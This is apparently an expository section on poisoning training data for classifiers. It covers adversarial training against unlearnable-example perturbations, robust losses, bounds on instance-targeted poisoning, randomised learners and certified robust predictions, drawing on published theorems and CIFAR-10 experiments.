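If a perturbed input x̂ lies within r of the clean input x, then x also lies within r of x̂. Suppose a classifier gets x wrong. An adversary who starts at x̂ can move to x, where the prediction is wrong, so the classifier also fails the robust test at x̂. Averaging over all examples gives the theorem of Tao and colleagues:

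ordinary error on clean data ≤ robust error on perturbed data at radius r.

This guarantee holds for every classifier and every distribution, and the same argument works for other losses. A learner that never sees the clean data can therefore limit its error on clean data by adversarial training on the perturbed data. The guarantee requires a training radius at least as large as the adversary's, but a larger radius may make it looser.

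The argument also works for a finite sample, even if the adversary sees the whole sample before perturbing it. The number of errors on the hidden clean sample is at most the number of robust errors on the perturbed one. The clean examples are still independent draws, so the usual bound for a class of VC dimension d applies, and the true ordinary error exceeds the robust training error by at most an amount of order √(d/n). For large neural networks, this amount is too large for the bound to be useful.

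In the earlier example, with one strong feature of mean ±2 and 100 weak features of mean ±0.3, the Bayes error is 0.016%. An adversary with r = 0.6 can reverse all the weak features in the training data, so that they point to the wrong label. The Bayes classifier for the perturbed data then has an error of 91.7% on clean data. Adversarial training at radius 0.6 defends against this by ignoring the weak features, since an attack could reverse them again. The resulting classifier uses only the strong feature and has an error of 2.3% on clean data. The theorem's upper bound on that error is 8.1%, the classifier's robust error on the perturbed data.

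### A bound that depends only on the clean distribution

The theorem's bound depends on the perturbed data, which the adversary chooses. A bound that depends only on the clean distribution follows in three steps, which Tao and colleagues do not take:

1. Let g be a robust Bayes classifier for the clean data at radius 2r. Every point within r of x̂ lies within 2r of x, so the robust error of g on the perturbed data at radius r is at most the clean robust Bayes error at radius 2r.
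2. A classifier f that minimises the robust error on the perturbed data does at least as well there as g.
3. By the theorem, the ordinary error of f on clean data is at most its robust error on the perturbed data. Therefore

ordinary error of f ≤ robust Bayes error of the clean distribution at radius 2r.

In the Gaussian example with r = σ/2, the robust Bayes error at radius σ is 15.9%, so no perturbation of the training data can raise the ordinary error of f above 15.9%. The actual error may be much lower. After the stripe attack, every classifier with the lowest robust error predicts 0 for x up to 0 and 1 from σ/2 on, so its ordinary error is at most 3.7%. An adversary who shifts both classes to the right by σ/2 causes an error of 3.7%.

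Neither Tao and colleagues nor the later papers on these attacks show that the 2r bound is tight, but a small example shows that no smaller bound holds for every distribution and every minimiser. Half of the data is at 0 with label 1, and half is at 3r with label 0. The adversary moves the two groups to r and 2r, where they conflict at radius r, so the lowest robust error on the perturbed data is 50%. A constant classifier attains it and has an ordinary error of 50% on the clean data, which equals the clean robust Bayes error at radius 2r. A threshold at 2.5r also attains the lowest robust error, but it makes no ordinary errors. The bound therefore covers the worst minimiser, and a learner may do better.

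### Results on images

Tao and colleagues tested six attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which could change every pixel value by up to 8/255. They trained a ResNet-18 network on the perturbed images and measured its accuracy on clean test images. They used the same 8/255 limit for adversarial training.

| Perturbation of the training images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 85.2% |
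| L2C, an earlier learned attack | 15.8% | 82.8% |
| Separate for each image, towards a wrong class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| Separate for each image, towards the correct class | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One pattern per class, towards a wrong class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
| One pattern per class, towards the correct class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

Random patterns reduced the accuracy of ordinary training to the level of guessing among ten classes, probably because the network learned the patterns instead of the objects. Adversarial training restored most of the accuracy in every case, though on untampered data it lowered ordinary accuracy, as it usually does. Adding random noise to the images during training took less computation but was much less effective, and accuracy stayed below 28% against five of the six attacks.

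The best training radius can be smaller than the adversary's. In another experiment, where the perturbations had a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, the best radius was about 0.4 for the class-wide patterns aimed at a class, 0.25 for the image-specific perturbations and 0.1 for the random patterns. The theorem's guarantee does not cover these smaller radii, but training with them reduces ordinary accuracy less.

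The 2r bound suggests that these attacks leave enough information in the training images to label the originals correctly. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, which is more than 4r (0.125), so the robust Bayes error of the training images at radius 2r is zero. A learner that reached the minimum robust error on the perturbed images would also label all the clean originals correctly, though it could still misclassify new images.

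Adversarial training is less effective against more recent attacks. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) perturbs images to raise an estimate of the training data's Bayes error. On CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8/255 raised the estimate from 5.7% to 24.5%. Accuracy on clean test images fell from about 95% to 28.1% with ordinary training, and adversarial training restored it only to 74.5%. When half of the training images were clean, accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 91.2% for training on the clean half alone. With an earlier attack, adding the perturbed half raised accuracy to 92.5%.

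The method guarantees that the estimated Bayes error of the perturbed data does not fall, but this estimate is a poor guide to the error on clean data. If an adversary in the Gaussian example shifts each class by σ/2 towards the other, the Bayes error of the training data rises from 2.3% to 6.7%, but the best threshold stays at 0 and the clean error at 2.3%. The stripe attack lowers the Bayes error of the training data to zero but ruins the classifier. The CIFAR-10 estimate also depends on similarities between features computed by a network. In pixel values, images of different classes remain at least 0.149 apart after the attack, so some classifier still separates them perfectly. The experimental drop in accuracy is better evidence that the attack works than the rise in the estimate.

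*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reviews attacks designed to resist adversarial training. Two of them, REM and SEM, work only if the training radius is less than half of the adversary's. Another, ENTF, can also weaken adversarial training. The theorem allows this because it bounds the ordinary error only by the robust error on the perturbed data. If an attack keeps this robust error high, the ordinary error can be high too.

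### When test inputs are perturbed as well

Adversarial training on perturbed data can restore ordinary accuracy and still leave the classifier open to attacks at test time. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, demonstrated this with training perturbations of up to 8/255. They trained at the usual radius of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at the same radius:

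| Dataset | Robust accuracy, clean training data | Robust accuracy, perturbed training data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| SVHN | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.5% | 12.5% |

Under the attack, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so someone who checked only ordinary accuracy would miss the attack. Four earlier attacks, which aimed to lower ordinary accuracy, changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about two percentage points.

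The perturbations make fragile features look more reliable than they are. In the example with one strong and 100 weak features, suppose the adversary strengthens every feature by 0.6, so the weak means become ±0.9 in the training data. Adversarial training at radius 0.6 only undoes this shift, returning the weak means to ±0.3, their true values without an attack. The learner therefore learns the ordinary Bayes classifier, whose robust error at radius 0.6 is 95.7%. A training radius of 0.9 cancels the weak features and gives a robust error of 8.1%, the lowest possible at a test radius of 0.6.

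The 2022 paper proves that a training radius of 2r is enough for any distribution if the adversary can move both training and test inputs by up to r. A test-time attack can reach any point within r of the clean input x, and all these points lie within 2r of x̂. The robust error on clean data at radius r is therefore at most the robust error on the perturbed data at radius 2r. By the same derivation as before, a classifier that minimises the robust error on the perturbed data at radius 2r has a robust error on clean data at radius r of at most the clean robust Bayes error at radius 3r. In the Gaussian example with r = σ/2, this bound is 30.9%, while the robust Bayes error at radius r is 6.7%.

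In practice, a training radius smaller than 2r was enough. On CIFAR-10, a training radius of 14/255 raised robust accuracy from 35.4% to 48.6%, slightly above the 47.0% from training on clean data at 8/255, but ordinary accuracy fell from 88.1% to 80.0%. Finding a good radius also takes many training runs, and a learner who doesn't know how far the adversary moved the data cannot calculate a safe value.

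### A joint defence

A dataset may contain a few completely false examples, and the test inputs may also be perturbed. Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, guard against both, and against sampling error, the difference between a finite sample and the distribution it comes from. Their "holistic robust" loss is the highest average loss over the test distributions that are plausible given the training data. It has three settings: the corruption rate η, the set of perturbations allowed at test time, and an allowance s for sampling error.

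The plausible test distributions are those reachable from the training sample in two steps. The first step moves up to a fraction η of the examples anywhere and the others only within the allowed perturbations. The second changes the probabilities by at most s in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. With η = 0 and s = 0, only the allowed perturbations remain, and the loss is exactly that of adversarial training.

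Bennouna and colleagues prove that, if the adversary stays strictly within these limits, the loss is at least as high as the true test loss with probability at least

1 − exp(−sn + O(1)).

The guarantee covers all settings of a network's weights at once, so it applies to the weights that training selects. It assumes the loss is bounded and the examples were independent before the corruption. The constant in O(1) does not depend on the number of weights.

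Training repeats three steps on each batch of examples:

1. An attack algorithm perturbs the inputs, as in adversarial training.
2. The method gives more weight to examples with high losses. It takes up to a share η of the weight from the lowest losses and assigns it to the highest possible loss, then shifts the weights further within the allowance s.
3. The learner adjusts the network to reduce the weighted loss.

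Suppose four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0, the highest possible loss is 2.0, and η is 25%. If we ignore sampling error, the second step replaces the loss of 0.2 with another 2.0, which raises the average from 0.8 to 1.25. The learner doesn't know which example is false, so it assumes the worst case, that the false example is the one with the lowest loss. In practice, the method uses the highest loss in the batch instead of the highest possible loss, and the attack search is only approximate, so the proof does not strictly certify the trained networks.

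Bennouna and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 under three conditions, separately and together: training on only a random quarter of the training data, randomly flipping 10% of the training labels, and adding perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.1 to the test inputs. The table gives average test errors over ten runs.

| Problems present | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Joint method |
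|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Perturbed test inputs | 35.4% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| Small sample and flipped labels | 28.8% | 30.1% | 25.3% |
| Small sample and perturbed test inputs | 43.9% | 33.8% | 33.0% |
| All three | 52.2% | 40.6% | 36.6% |

Combining two separate defences worked less well. When Bennouna and colleagues added adversarial training to an existing defence against corrupted training data, the error with all three problems was 45.2%, higher than with adversarial training alone. The joint method improved most on adversarial training when some labels were wrong. But those labels were chosen at random, so the experiment does not test how well the method resists an adversary who picks the most damaging examples.

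## Corruption aimed at a single test point

An adversary may care about only one prediction. A loan applicant who can tamper with a bank's training data, to take an example from Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, only needs the bank's classifier to approve one application. Researchers call such an attack instance-targeted poisoning. It proceeds as follows:

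1. Chance draws n training examples and one test example (x, y), all independently from the same distribution.
2. The adversary sees all of them and replaces up to ηn of the training examples with anything it likes.
3. The learner trains on the result, without knowing which input is the target, and then predicts a label for x.

The targeted error is the probability that this prediction is wrong when the adversary makes the most harmful replacements for each test example. Under malicious and nasty noise, by contrast, the adversary doesn't know the test example.

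### Why average error misses the risk

The usual guarantees assume that the test example is independent of the training data. Here the adversary chooses part of the training data based on the test example, so the guarantees no longer apply.

Suppose that 100 unrelated groups of inputs each make up just under 0.1% of the data, and η = 0.1%, so the adversary can relabel every training example from one group. A learner that fits the training labels then gets that group wrong and everything else right, so its average error on fresh examples is about 0.1%. But a targeted adversary relabels whichever group contains the test input. Inputs from all 100 groups are therefore vulnerable, and the targeted error is about 10%. Testing the trained classifier on other examples would not reveal this, because its error on them would still be about 0.1%.

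### When a perfect rule exists

If some rule in the class labels every clean example correctly, the lowest targeted error that a learner can guarantee is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. Hanneke and colleagues prove both the upper and lower bounds. For the lower bound, they take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. They make one input very common and give each of the others a probability of η/2. A rare input typically appears at most ηn times in a sample of size n, so the adversary can relabel every occurrence. The other examples carry no information about that input's label, so the learner can only guess it.

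With large samples, the rare inputs can each have a probability of almost 2η. The adversary can then make both labels equally common at the target input, as under nasty noise. Every learner is wrong on these inputs half of the time on average over the possible labellings, so for some labelling its targeted error is about (d − 1)η, or 0.9% at d = 10 and η = 0.1%.

To prove the upper bound, Hanneke and colleagues split the training data into about 7ηn blocks, train a separate classifier on each block and take a majority vote. With 100,000 examples and η = 0.1%, this gives 700 blocks of about 143 examples. The adversary can change 100 examples, so it controls at most 100 votes. It needs 350 votes to make the majority wrong at x, so at least 250 classifiers would have to be wrong there without any tampering. An optimal learner trained on 143 clean examples has an expected error of at most 6.9%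 at d = 10. By Markov's inequality, at most 19% of test examples are misclassified by 250 or more of the 700 classifiers when there is no tampering.

Larger blocks would make each classifier more accurate but leave fewer votes for the adversary to overcome. Hanneke and colleagues prove that the targeted error can in general be kept to at most 42dη, which is 42% in this example, but their lower bound is only dη/32. They leave the exact constant open.

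The vote may produce a classifier outside the class. For halfspaces, the same work also gives a method that returns a halfspace, but its guarantee is of order d³η.

### The poisoned coin

Noisy labels make a targeted attack much more effective. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) do not assume that any rule in the class is perfect, and measure a learner's excess error over the clean error of the best rule. They prove that the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. At d = 10 and η = 0.1%, ignoring constants, √(dη) is 10%, compared with 1% for dη.

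The square root appears even in a problem with only one input, whose label is 1 with probability p, like the toss of a biased coin. The learner sees n tosses, some of which the adversary has altered, and must predict one more toss that the adversary has already seen. Without an attack, the learner can tell from a large sample which side is more common, so its error approaches the Bayes error, min(p, 1 − p).

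Let F(b) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 when the sample looks like tosses of a coin with bias b. If the test toss is 1, the adversary changes some 1s to 0s, so that the sample appears to have bias p − η. If the test toss is 0, it raises the apparent bias to p + η. With a large sample, the learner's error is therefore

p × (1 − F(p − η)) + (1 − p) × F(p + η),

and this exceeds the Bayes error by at least

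½ × (F(p + η) − F(p − η)).

A good learner has to predict 0 when p is well below 1/2 and 1 when p is well above it, so F must rise from near 0 to near 1 in between. The adversary does the most damage where F is steepest. A more gradual rise reduces this damage, but it makes the learner predict the less likely label more often, even on uncorrupted data.

Suppose F rises in a straight line from 0 at ½ − w to 1 at ½ + w. The worst excess error over all values of p is then η/(2w) + w/4. The attack causes the first term, and the learner's own hesitation causes the second. At η = 0.1% this gives

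| Half-width w of the climb | Excess due to the attack | Excess due to hesitation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.0% | 0.25% | 5.3% |
| 4.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 0.25% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

The best width is √(2η), and the total is then √(η/2).

No other shape of F gives an excess of smaller order than √η. If F does not make most of its rise within about √η of 1/2, the excess is already of order √η without an attack. If it does, that interval contains only about 1/√η windows of width 2η, so F must rise by order √η in at least one of them.

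For a class of VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues use d coins, each with its own bias. Every example shows one toss of a randomly chosen coin. Only about n/d training examples show the same coin as the test example, and the adversary can make all its ηn changes among them. It therefore controls a fraction dη of the relevant data, and the √η in the excess error becomes √(dη). With ten coins and η = 0.1%, using the best straight line for each coin gives an excess error of 7.1%.

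This reduction to a single coin has a gap, because the learner could infer the tenth coin's bias from the other nine if the biases followed a pattern. Chornomaz and colleagues close the gap by drawing each bias independently from a distribution that is hard for every learner. They also show that collecting more data does not help, since for every learner some fixed distribution allows an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many sample sizes.

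The constants in their theorem's lower and upper bounds are far apart. At d = 10 and η = 0.1%, the lower bound is 0.3% and the upper bound is above 100%, so the upper bound guarantees nothing.

### Why the learner has to randomise

If a learner always predicts the more common side, its predictions jump, and more data makes the jump sharper. With a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of 1s has a standard deviation of 500. At η = 0.1%, the adversary can change 1,000 tosses, which is enough to produce the majority it wants 97.7% of the time. The learner's error is therefore 97.7%, although the Bayes error is 50%. With ten million tosses, the adversary almost always succeeds.

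Hanneke and colleagues prove that every deterministic learner has this weakness:

1. The probability that the learner predicts 1 on clean tosses changes continuously with p. It is 0 at p = 0 and 1 at p = 1, since otherwise the learner would fail even when every toss is the same. At some p in between it is exactly 1/2.
2. At this p, half of all samples lead to each prediction. By a theorem of Michel Talagrand, almost every sample can then be turned into one that leads to the wrong prediction by changing about √(n ln n) tosses.

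This number is a vanishing fraction of n, so even a tiny η is enough to push the error close to 1.

Deterministic learners can still be useful when the labels have little noise. Let L again be the clean error of the best rule in the class. With a suitable learner on each block, the voting method has a targeted error of at most a constant times L plus a term of order dη. No deterministic learner can achieve a constant below 2.

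A randomised learner can keep F gradual at any sample size. For the coin, it can pick about 1/η tosses at random and predict their majority. At η = 0.1%, that is about 1,000 tosses, and the adversary has changed one of them on average. If the coin is fair, a single change switches the majority to the outcome the adversary wants only about 2.5% of the time.

The learner's randomness is public if the adversary sees the random bits before altering the data, and private if it does not. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that any guarantee achievable under private randomness is also achievable under public randomness. Their construction draws one number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 at x if the original learner would do so with probability at least u.

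For the straight-line learner, drawing u amounts to choosing a random cut-off between ½ − w and ½ + w for the share of 1s. An adversary who sees the cut-off can exploit it only if the true share is within η of it. The adversary can choose p to match a deterministic learner's cut-off, but not a random one, because p is fixed before the learner draws u.

### Stability and differential privacy

For a finite class of N rules, Chornomaz and colleagues choose rule h with probability proportional to

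exp(−t × training error of h), where t = √(ln N / η).

Rules with fewer training errors have higher probability, but no rule's probability depends strongly on a few examples. Altering a fraction η of the data changes each training error by at most η, which multiplies each rule's probability by a factor between exp(−2tη) and exp(2tη). With two rules and η = 0.1%, no probability changes by more than about 5% of its original value. A larger t would put more probability on accurate rules but make the prediction easier to manipulate. The chosen t balances these effects and gives an excess error of order √(η ln N) once the sample is large enough.

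This selection rule is the exponential mechanism from differential privacy, a privacy standard that requires that changing one person's record barely alters the probability of any output. The guarantee weakens gradually as more records change, so it also limits what an adversary who changes ηn records can do. Resisting targeted poisoning is less demanding than differential privacy in one respect, because only the prediction at the test input has to be stable.

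If the class is infinite, the learner first reduces it to a finite one. It picks about √(d/(4η)) random examples from one half of the data and keeps one rule for each way the class can label them. It then applies the exponential mechanism to the other half. At d = 10 and η = 0.1%, it picks 50 examples, and the chance that any of them is corrupted is at most 10%, even if the adversary uses its whole budget on that half.

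### Attacks that use only correct labels

A targeted attack need not involve false labels. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, consider an adversary who replaces training examples with other correctly labelled ones. Suppose a deterministic learner gets a chosen input wrong with probability q over the draw of n clean training examples. The adversary can raise this probability to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

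√(n ln(1/(qγ)))

examples. For n = 1,000,000 and q = γ = 1%, this is 3,035 examples, or 0.3% of the data.

The proof relies on concentration of measure, the same phenomenon as in Talagrand's theorem. The training sets that lead to the error have total probability q, and nearly every other training set differs from one of them in only a few thousand examples. The adversary replaces those examples. The theorem shows that suitable replacements exist, but finding them may be difficult. (Mahloujifar and colleagues apply the same argument to test inputs. In many high-dimensional distributions, most inputs lie close to any region that contains a fixed share of the probability, including the region where a classifier errs.)

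This result does not contradict the guarantee of order dη, because the attack needs an input that the learner already gets wrong with noticeable probability. If 700 independently trained classifiers vote and each is rarely wrong at x, the probability q of a wrong majority is so small that the formula gives a far larger number of replacements.

Avrim Blum, Steve Hanneke, Jian Qian and Han Shao studied a different adversary in 2021, who may add any number of correctly labelled examples but cannot remove any. The damage then depends heavily on the learner. Let x be uniform between −1 and 1, with label 1 exactly when x is positive, and compare two ways of placing a threshold:

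- Halfway between the largest label-0 input and the smallest label-1 input. Added examples can only narrow the gap between these two inputs. With 1,000 clean examples, the adversary can cause an error on about 0.1% of inputs on average, compared with an ordinary error of 0.05%.
- Halfway between the average label-0 input and the average label-1 input. By adding huge numbers of label-0 examples near 0 and label-1 examples near 1, the adversary can move the threshold almost to 0.5. It can move it almost to −0.5 in the same way, so about half of all inputs are vulnerable.

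### Certifying single predictions

A learner can also report how much corruption each prediction withstands. The voting method gives this figure with almost no extra computation. If 600 of 700 classifiers predict 1 at x, the adversary must change at least 250 votes to reach a tie, and each altered example affects at most one vote. Changing up to 249 examples therefore cannot change the prediction.

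This certificate guarantees stability, but the prediction may still be wrong. A learner that ignores its data and always predicts 0 is perfectly stable. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) presents a learner that certifies correctness instead. For each input, it outputs a label and a corruption level. The label is guaranteed to be correct if the class contains a perfect rule for the clean data and the adversary has corrupted no more than that fraction of the examples.

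To calculate the level, the learner finds the fewest training errors that any rule can make while predicting 0 at x, and the fewest while predicting 1. Suppose these numbers are 300 and 40 for a training set of 10,000 examples. If the adversary has corrupted at most 299 examples, the perfect rule contradicts at most 299 labels. Every rule that predicts 0 at x contradicts at least 300, so the correct label must be 1. The learner can therefore certify the label 1 up to a corruption rate of 2.99%. Ordinary empirical risk minimisation can find both numbers if the learner adds many copies of x to the training set, labelled 0 in one run and 1 in the other.

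This learner's label is correct whenever the corruption is within the level it states, but an adversary can lower that level. Balcan and colleagues determine exactly which inputs keep a level of at least η under every attack of size η. An input x does so exactly when every rule that differs from the perfect rule on at most 2η of the clean sample gives x the same label as the perfect rule. If one of these rules labels x differently, the adversary can relabel half of the training examples on which that rule and the perfect rule differ, and no learner can then tell which of the two is correct.

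For thresholds on uniformly distributed inputs, this leaves a fraction of about 4η of the inputs uncertified, or 4% at η = 1%. For halfspaces through the centre of a nine-dimensional ball, with inputs distributed uniformly over the ball, Balcan and colleagues calculate that a learner with enough data can certify more than 80% of inputs when 1% of the examples are corrupted.

These certificates depend on the class containing a perfect rule. Balcan and colleagues extend them to classes without one, with a weaker guarantee. An adversary can then make a certified prediction wrong, but only at inputs where every low-error rule in the class is also wrong.
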